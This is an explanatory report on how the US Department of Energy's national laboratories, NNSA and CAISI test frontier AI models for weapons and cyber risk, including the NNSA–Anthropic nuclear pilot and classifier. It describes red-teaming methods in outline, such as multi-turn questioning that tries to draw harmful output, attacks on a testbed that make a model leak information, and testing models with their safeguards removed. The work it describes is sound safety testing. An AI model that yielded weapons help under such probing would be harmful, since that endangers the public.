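# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as Testing Sites for Frontier AI

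## What the laboratories are and why AI companies need them for some tests

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's energy policy, its nuclear weapons, and much of its basic research in the physical sciences. It oversees 17 national laboratories, large research centres whose staff include weapons designers, chemists, biologists and computer scientists. Since 2024 some of these laboratories have tested commercial AI models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The laboratories also build and use AI for their own research. In its AI strategy, the Department of Energy (2025) described its mission as meeting the country's energy, environmental and nuclear challenges through science and technology, which is broad enough to cover both kinds of work.

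### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

Three of the 17 are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile and tries to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. According to the Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, NNSA's work includes predicting how existing weapons will age, designing and manufacturing new ones, and detecting illicit nuclear activity abroad. Judging an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowledge from both the weapons and the detection work, because the examiner has to know how a weapon works and where someone trying to build one is likely to get stuck. The department leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of AI models through NNSA.

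Ten more laboratories belong to the department's Office of Science, among them Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. That office is responsible for most of the department's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology and the environment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The remaining four laboratories belong to other parts of the department. One of them, Idaho National Laboratory, operates test reactors. It is also working with the chip maker NVIDIA on a reactor that AI would run, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

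Weapons work and science are less separate at the laboratories than they are on the organisation chart. Oak Ridge, now a science laboratory, began in the same wartime atomic bomb project as Los Alamos. Ten of the 17 laboratories belong to the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group formed in November 2024, so testing of AI models extends well beyond the three sites that design weapons.

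### Who runs a laboratory, and who decides what it does

The federal government owns the laboratories but, according to slides from Jefferson Lab, runs only one itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The others are run by contractors, which may be universities, groups of universities, nonprofits or companies. Iowa State University runs Ames Laboratory, Stanford University runs SLAC, and the nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute has run Pacific Northwest since the 1960s without ever having to compete for the contract.

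The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to the wartime Manhattan Project and to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, through which Congress continued it in peacetime. The government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor manages the laboratory day to day. The main advantage is easier recruitment, because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff. The management fee at the science laboratories averages less than 1% of the operating budget, according to the DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

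A laboratory director therefore cannot turn a laboratory into an AI testing house or an AI developer on their own authority. The president and the Secretary of Energy direct the laboratories' work. In November 2025, President Trump put the Secretary in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and told him to use the laboratories for it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added an instruction to use the same programme to develop AI for national security missions. Congress controls the money and can limit a programme by withholding it. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, complained of such a limit in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

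The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal status that bears directly on their use as examiners. The government had 41 such centres as of February 2026. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for the Congressional Research Service, sets out the rules for them. They may see government and supplier data, including commercial secrets, that ordinary contractors may not. In exchange, they must be objective and independent, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their activities to the agency that sponsors them. They may not use their privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. They may work for another agency when no private firm has the necessary capability.

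These terms are reassuring for an AI company handing over its unreleased models, which are trade secrets, for testing. Because the laboratories may also work for other agencies, a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, can draw on laboratory staff it does not employ. The terms do not guarantee how the centres operate in practice. Gallo lists the effectiveness of agencies' oversight of the centres, and the centres' "mission creep" into new fields, among the issues of continuing interest to Congress.

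### The vocabulary of testing

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in January 2025, but newer models have long since surpassed it. That month, the company announced that it would put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the three weapons laboratories to use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. American policy also has a narrower term, "covered frontier model", from an executive order in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to models whose skill at cyber operations passes a threshold, so it would not cover a model that is dangerous only in chemistry. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

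An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Livermore and DOE's energy security office have built the Mjölnir testbed for one kind of evaluation, as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes. A power company uploads a model and runs a set of attacks on it to measure how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or make it leak information. The company can compare the results for several models before choosing one.

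In *red-teaming*, which is less structured than an evaluation with fixed questions, experts try to draw harmful output from a model. A weapons physicist might pose as a graduate student, ask for a calculation that looks harmless, and then build on the answer over twenty more questions to see whether and when the model refuses. Red-teaming can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to write a question about, but its results depend heavily on who does it and for how long, so they are harder to compare between models than scores on fixed questions.

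*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with their other resources alone. Suppose that 50 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 50 have the same resources plus the model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 15/50 − 10/50, or 10 percentage points. A model that recites a published textbook may produce alarming text but give no uplift, because the person could have read the textbook. Energy officials sometimes use the word in its everyday sense of a gain in productivity. Rian Bahran, who oversees reactor programmes at DOE, used it this way when he told POWER that the Idaho project went beyond "incremental 'uplift' improvements".

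*Capability-building* is work that creates or applies AI for science, energy or weapons, as opposed to testing models for risk. A clear example is Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle that NNSA announced in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). NNSA used AI as a tool to develop the vehicle, along with supercomputers and 3D printing, and claims that it went from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost than usual.

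### Restricted Data and the missing answer key

An AI company can arrange many tests itself. It can hire chemists and virologists, pay outside firms to attack its safeguards, and run trials with novices. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is different because of a legal category called Restricted Data.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides they should be, but Restricted Data counts as secret from the moment it exists. DOE applies the category even to information that private individuals work out without access to government files.

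Suppose a company wants to test whether its model can solve a problem in weapon design. Someone has to check the model's answer against the correct one, which is Restricted Data. To hold that data lawfully, the company would need cleared staff, approved premises and computers, and the government's permission. An ordinary AI company's offices and cloud servers do not meet those conditions. If the company hired physicists without access to the data to write an answer key from the open literature, they could not confirm that the key was right, and a correct key would itself be Restricted Data. The scores are sensitive too, because telling a company that its model answered a particular question correctly, while the company still has that answer, confirms a weapons secret.

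Security clearances for a few employees do not solve the problem. A clearance lets a person see a secret only in an approved place and for an approved purpose, so they cannot take it back to the office. OpenAI has researchers with clearances, and Engadget reported that they would review how the weapons laboratories used its models.

Model outputs therefore have to be graded where the classified information needed to check them is already held. The laboratories first supply experts with security clearances, who can tell an error that sounds plausible from a real step towards a weapon. A company's own staff have no lawful way to check that judgement, however good they are at physics.

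The laboratories' computers matter for a similar reason. Some test questions are themselves classified, and typing one into a company's public service would disclose it. Testers must either run the model on a computer that the government has approved for classified work or use unclassified questions as substitutes. Jacob Wentz notes in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks with no outside connection. He adds that these networks are still vulnerable to attack, and that the unclassified research systems around them are less isolated. A company that places a valuable model on laboratory systems therefore also takes on some risk.

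Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each hold data that they cannot easily share even with one another. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how they trained a common language model using a method called federated learning. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data, which stayed on site, and sent out only the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Software averaged the three sets of weights into one model and returned it for the next round. Siva Rajamanickam, the Sandia researcher who led the project, said that commercial models often do poorly on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they have had no access to this specialised material. He was explaining why the laboratories wanted their own model, not reporting a safety finding, but his remark suggests that the nuclear danger of a commercial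 model would lie less in secrets it has memorised than in what it could piece together from public sources.

Experimental facilities matter when an AI model's answer can't be checked just by reading it. Testing whether a proposed material behaves as a model predicts takes a test reactor, an X-ray or neutron source, or a large simulation, and DOE has all of these. These facilities matter relatively more in chemistry and biology, which have no counterpart to Restricted Data. Some information in those fields is classified, but a company can lawfully write and grade many of its own test questions. It goes to the laboratories for their skill and equipment, and for any classified knowledge of threats the government holds.

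### Names and dates

Department of Energy (DOE) web pages from late 2026 call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The department's *What is Super Intelligence? (SI)* applies the term to any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on 29 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that his order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. Calling a system SI therefore does not indicate how capable it is.

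The table below lists the main events, starting with President Biden's order in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The date of his later National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) comes from a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. President Trump's first AI order of his second term is in the Federal Register (2025), and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that he has since replaced NSM-25. The last entry has the weakest support, a short trade-press item called *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*.

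| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 2024 | National laboratories begin testing commercial models for weapons risks |
| 2024 | DOE proposes FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology) |
| October 2024 | President Biden signs NSM-25 on AI and national security |
| November 2024 | Federal agencies form the TRAINS Taskforce |
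| 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American AI leadership |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will supply models to the three weapons laboratories |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan |
| 24 November 2025 | President Trump creates the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363 |
| February 2026 | DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission challenges, as POWER reports |
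| April 2026 | DOE and Livermore launch the Mjölnir testbed, as FedScoop reports |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary scheme for access to models before release |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11 |
| 24 June 2026 | NNSA announces Aires Tide |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI |
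| November 2026 | The Genesis Mission completes its first year, with $2.5 billion in industry commitments, as FedScoop reports |
| December 2026 | DOE reports Genesis Mission research teams in all 50 states |

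## How the task of testing was divided among agencies

In two directives between October 2023 and October 2024, President Biden gave DOE the lead in testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, and a share of the chemical and biological testing. President Trump has since revoked both directives. DOE still has a testing role, but the main public document supporting that role is now a nonbinding 2024 agreement with the Commerce Department.

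### Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to develop a plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models, and to carry it out as far as the budget allowed. A testbed is a controlled computing environment for running a model and recording what it does. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, proliferation, chemical or biological threat, or a threat to critical infrastructure or energy security. The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to work with the Department of Energy (DOE) on making testbeds available. DOE's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce restates this instruction.

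A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell Commerce about the training and share the results of its red-team tests. But companies did not have to submit their models for testing, and the order did not let DOE demand them. DOE could build a testbed for nuclear risk, but it could run a commercial model on it only if a company chose to supply one.

### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

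In the summer of 2024, the two departments signed a memorandum of understanding that settled who would ask companies for models and who would test them for what. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed it on 22 July, and Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, signed it on 22 August.

Commerce took on negotiations with AI companies for both departments' access to models. DOE would lead nuclear and radiological evaluations, both classified and unclassified. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations for most other dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber threats and loss of control over a model. DOE would also perform classified and unclassified chemical and biological evaluations before and after a model's release, so both departments could run unclassified tests for these threats on the same model.

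Commerce could also request time on the laboratories' supercomputers. Commerce staff with a clearance and a need to know could request time on classified cloud testbeds. DOE would brief cleared Commerce staff on the results of classified tests where appropriate. Laboratory employees would take part when DOE or NNSA directed them to, within the terms of their laboratories' operating contracts.

The agreement sets no deadlines for tests and transfers no money, and each department pays its own costs. Under its terms, it creates no legal obligations. It runs for five years, until August 2029, unless either department leaves earlier with 30 days' notice. The departments cited Order 14110 as background but relied on older statutes, including the Department of Energy Organization Act, for their authority to sign, so the agreement could outlast the order.

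### National Security Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024 Biden turned much of this arrangement into presidential instructions. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, divided the testing by subject and by whether it was classified. The AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that later became CAISI, would lead unclassified pre-release testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for a model's ability to act autonomously. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would run classified cyber tests. DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, would handle classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks, and the memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role.

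Biden assigned classified chemical and biological tests to the government as a whole, without naming a lead agency, and told DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute to write a roadmap for them. DOE also had to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests, while Homeland Security supplied information on threats and helped interpret the results.

The memorandum counted its deadlines in days from signature. The table converts the main ones into dates.

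| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models can aid offensive cyber operations |
| 21 February 2025 | DOE, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
| 22 April 2025 | DOE | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it |
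| 22 May 2025 | DOE, Homeland Security and the institute | Write the roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | DOE | Start the chemical and biological pilot project, and send the president a first yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological findings |
| 21 July 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Send the president a first yearly report on its safety assessments |

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, when the agencies were working for a president who had already revoked Order 14110. DOE's obligation was also looser than NSA's, because DOE only had to "seek to develop" its tests, while NSA had to develop its own.

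An agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a model looked dangerous, the institute was the main channel to its developer. For example, if NNSA had found that a new model could correct a flawed weapon calculation, it would have told the institute, which would have raised the matter with the company. The institute might not have been free to reveal which answer had caused the concern.

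Companies could refuse any of this testing. The instruction to test two models before release was "subject to private sector cooperation", and NSM-25 described both the institute's unclassified testing and the other agencies' classified testing as voluntary.

NSM-25 also gave DOE a good deal of work unrelated to testing other developers' models. Even at the height of the testing agenda, the White House wanted the laboratories to help build AI as well as test it. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) listed testing AI models for nuclear risks alongside designing large facilities for AI in science and speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. The department presented all of these as building on its existing AI work, including FASST, its own proposal to build AI systems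 for science, energy and security.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The AI Safety Institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce a month after NSM-25 to bring the agencies' testers together. Its founding members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense (with NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share expertise and equipment, and to develop new evaluations and conduct red-teaming jointly. A chemist at a DOE laboratory and a cyber specialist at NSA could then examine the same model without their agencies approaching the developer separately.

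NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI still convened the taskforce in May 2026. It describes the taskforce's members as interagency experts on AI and national security but does not name the ten laboratories, so it is hard to tell from outside which laboratories do most of the work. Revoking Biden's directives did not abolish the taskforce because no presidential directive had created it.

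### What happened to Biden's directives

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report and the order's instruction to DOE to build evaluation tools and testbeds. It did not end the agreement between DOE and Commerce. NSM-25 also stayed formally in force for another 16 months, even though Biden had issued it to fulfil a requirement of the revoked order.

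On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11. Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also treats NSM-25 as replaced in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

The White House text of NSPM-11 gives DOE several tasks, but not testing models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk. The Secretary of Energy helps plan secure computing centres and an AI test range for national security uses. The secretary also exchanges data and models with the defence and intelligence agencies, and works with willing companies to protect their technology from theft. The work with companies may include joint red-team exercises, but these are meant to stop a rival from stealing a model or copying it by distillation, which means training another model on its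 outputs.

Most of the testing in NSPM-11 concerns whether the AI that the government uses is reliable and secure. A model could pass all of these tests and still help someone make a nerve agent. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for this testing.

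Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, which may give DOE testing instructions that are not in the public text. NNSA's nuclear role probably depends little on such instructions, because its laboratories hold the Restricted Data. DOE's role in chemical and biological testing looks less secure, because other agencies and private firms can do much of that work and the order to run a pilot project lapsed with NSM-25.

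### CAISI as the point of contact

In July 2025, while NSM-25 was still formally in force, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. This division of labour is close to Biden's, but the plan set no deadlines for the tests and imposed no duty on companies. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the plan as a document of policy suggestions.

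One of those suggestions led NIST to relaunch its consortium of companies, universities and other organisations in May 2026. It had about 280 members, and one of its six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security. The 2024 agreement lets laboratory staff join the consortium under a separate arrangement. The consortium's value to them is hard to judge because, according to FedScoop, NIST had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments.

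CAISI's agreements with companies matter more, because they are how the government gets access to models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and evaluations before and after a model's release. NIST said that these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. The earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

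By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous capability from one that has it but refuses to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to get around a refusal.

The agreements allow DOE's laboratories to take part in testing but do not guarantee them a role. Evaluators from across the government "may participate", according to NIST, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST did not state how many of the 40 evaluations involved DOE or dealt with weapons risks. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which testing for nuclear risks often needs. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported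 that the models will undergo such tests, but NIST's wording establishes only that they can.

Secrecy creates a practical problem because a company wants to protect its model and a laboratory wants to protect its questions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had begun work on this problem in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The two are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential.

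### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a different group of agencies the lead on testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Section 3 assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking those capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for access to models before release.

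Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

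The order does not name DOE or the Secretary of Energy, and it does not mention nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological risk. The laboratories could still take part, either because the lead agencies must coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate" or because they must consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, which includes CAISI. Under the published text, however, the laboratories would be helping to measure how well AI models can hack.

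An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had lobbied against the draft and called the final order's shorter period "a game changer". He also wrote that the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. On his reading, the government would not review most new versions of existing models, even for cyber risk.

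How voluntary the system is in practice is open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, which assumes that they are free to decline. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that has seen the government act against a competitor may not feel free to refuse, whatever section 3(c) provides.

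The agencies finished the framework by the deadline. Constantin reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner listed the range of models it covers among the open questions. It may therefore go beyond cyber risk, or involve DOE, in ways that the order does not.

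Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director of NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money. The contractor-run DOE laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but Liu's examples are four others with experience in AI and cyber security. That is a sensible choice for a cyber benchmark, and it shows how little the order draws on what is distinctive about DOE's laboratories.

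*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes Order 14409 and NSPM-11 together as a more cautious turn by an administration that had given AI companies a relatively free hand. That description fits cyber risk, for which the government now has a formal review process, better than it fits weapons risk. By rescinding NSM-25, Trump removed the last published presidential instruction to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

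By mid-October, CAISI had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and control of it may also be changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing an unnamed White House official, that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House after problems coordinating with Commerce. The centre also has a role in the new framework, so the move would put the White House closer to the office that negotiates access to models.

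Chemical testing has continued outside Order 14409. On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, released a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISSI. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The project dates from a February 2025 agreement and shows that Commerce can develop unclassified chemical tests with a private partner.

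### Responsibilities as of December 2026

The table lists who is responsible for each kind of test, as far as public documents show. None of the instruments in it requires a company to hand over a model. The table includes the 2024 agreement on the assumption that neither department has withdrawn from it.

| Risk area | Responsible agency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | DOE-Commerce agreement of 2024, which is not binding. The instruction in NSM-25 has lapsed |
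| Chemical and biological, unclassified | CAISSI leads; DOE also tests | DOE-Commerce agreement; direction from the Commerce Secretary; voluntary agreements with companies |
| Chemical and biological, classified | DOE performs tests; no published lead agency | DOE-Commerce agreement. The roadmap and pilot project in NSM-25 have lapsed |
| Cyber, classified | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the director of NSA decides which models qualify | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
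| Cyber, unclassified | CAISSI | DOE-Commerce agreement; direction from the Commerce Secretary; voluntary agreements with companies |
| Autonomy and loss of control | CAISSI | DOE-Commerce agreement; voluntary agreements with companies |
| Reliability of AI in national security use | The agencies that use it, with test methods from NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | NSPM-11, sections 2(c) and 5(f) |

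## Testing models for nuclear and radiological risk

NNSA began testing a commercial AI model for nuclear risk in April 2024, six months before President Biden ordered such testing in NSM-25. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but it remains a detailed public description of what a nuclear test system for AI models should contain. NNSA has not said publicly how much of that system it built. Most public information about the testing itself comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

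### The system that NSM-25 described

In section 3.3(f)(iii) of the memorandum, the White House told DOE to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and its design is Restricted Data. A radiological weapon only spreads radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives. It is far less destructive but far easier to make, so a model might help someone make one without using any secret information.

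The system had to run both classified and unclassified tests. For the classified tests, DOE could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats, so a tester could give the model a real design problem and compare its answer with the real solution. Unclassified tests have to use substitutes, such as problems from published physics that require similar skills. These tests are easier to run and to discuss with a developer, but a good score does not show whether the model could solve the real problem.

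Biden asked for automated evaluations as well as red-teaming by people. In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a set of questions and scores the answers, so NNSA can run the same set on every new model and see whether scores are rising. DOE had to update these sets regularly. A set stops being informative once models answer nearly all of it correctly, or once the questions leak into training data.

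For red-teaming, DOE had to develop an interface through which experts could question a model directly. It also needed the technical and legal means to move models into its test facilities quickly and securely. The memorandum covered the government's own models, proprietary models and open-weight models. NNSA can download an open-weight model without permission because the developer has published the weights. For a proprietary model, it needs the developer's consent, and probably a contract that settles who may handle the model and what happens to the copy afterwards.

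The first evaluations had to cover the model as supplied and, where appropriate, versions that testers had modified to perform better, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). Testing the unmodified model shows what an ordinary customer could get from it, while testing a fine-tuned version comes closer to showing what a skilled group could get if it stole the weights or downloaded them legally.

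In its yearly assessment for the president, DOE had to summarise each evaluation, comment on whether its test methods were adequate, and recommend any corrective action, which could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The White House was therefore allowing for the possibility that a commercial model would produce nuclear secrets, which would be a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

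### A model's path through the tests

No single public document describes the full process of testing a model for nuclear risk. This outline combines NSM-25 with what Anthropic and NNSA have disclosed about their joint work, and fills some gaps by inference.

The developer first has to agree to supply the model. This step is well documented. NNSA's work with Anthropic was a voluntary partnership.

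NNSA needs a secure place to run the models it tests. Its staff tested Claude in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has disclosed whose computers ran the tests, or whether NNSA ever held the model's weights.

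FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has since authorised its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data, again with AWS. NNSA intends the cloud to support the Genesis Mission. It also looks suitable for model tests, but NNSA has not announced that it will host them. The 2024 tests presumably ran on a different system, since this is NNSA's first cloud for such data.

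Next, the experts question the model. NNSA staff did this with Claude for about a year, according to Anthropic. The number of testers, their hours and their questions are unpublished. The testers probably repeated some questions when testing a newer Claude model, because that is the simplest way to see whether the danger has grown.

Judging from the law, NNSA probably then has to decide how secret the results are. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that Restricted Data probably includes weapons information in an AI model's output, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer had used public information and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts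 together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.

Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the case is not binding on other courts, but the government's argument applies closely to language models, since combining scattered public information is one of the things they do best. If a model solved a weapon design problem during a test, the transcript could be Restricted Data as soon as the answer appeared. A reviewer would have to clear every prompt, answer or score before it left the building.

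The last step is to inform the company. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute was the main channel for warning a developer about a dangerous model. NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs to look for in conversations with Claude, written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it also received scores or examples of its model's answers, so it may not have learned which of Claude's answers were correct.

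### What the Anthropic pilot made public

The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Anthropic disclosed the pilot that November and expected it to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios there was a "national security imperative" in testing whether AI output could pose nuclear or radiological risks.

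Anthropic did not publish the findings. It planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public therefore knows which models NNSA tested, when the testing began and roughly how secure the setting was, but not whether Claude gave any useful help with a weapon.

NNSA went on to help Anthropic develop a way of detecting dangerous conversations, but this is only weak evidence of how Claude performed in the tests. It suggests that NNSA staff thought such conversations worth watching for, which may have been either because Claude had performed alarmingly well or because they expected a later model to. Both models in the pilot are now well behind the frontier, so even a full account of the results would reveal little about the Claude models of 2026.

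In November 2024, Axios asked whether partnerships like this one would survive the change of president. This one lasted at least until August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, when Anthropic announced that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations and that the two had built a classifier together.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

A classifier is a system that automatically sorts conversations into categories, in this case concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. The classifier looks for people who may be trying to use Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, but it does not measure or remove that knowledge.

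NNSA first used its red-teaming experience to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build the classifier.

NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier with synthetic prompts, which were written for the test. Anthropic generated hundreds of harmful and benign prompts based on examples that NNSA provided. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

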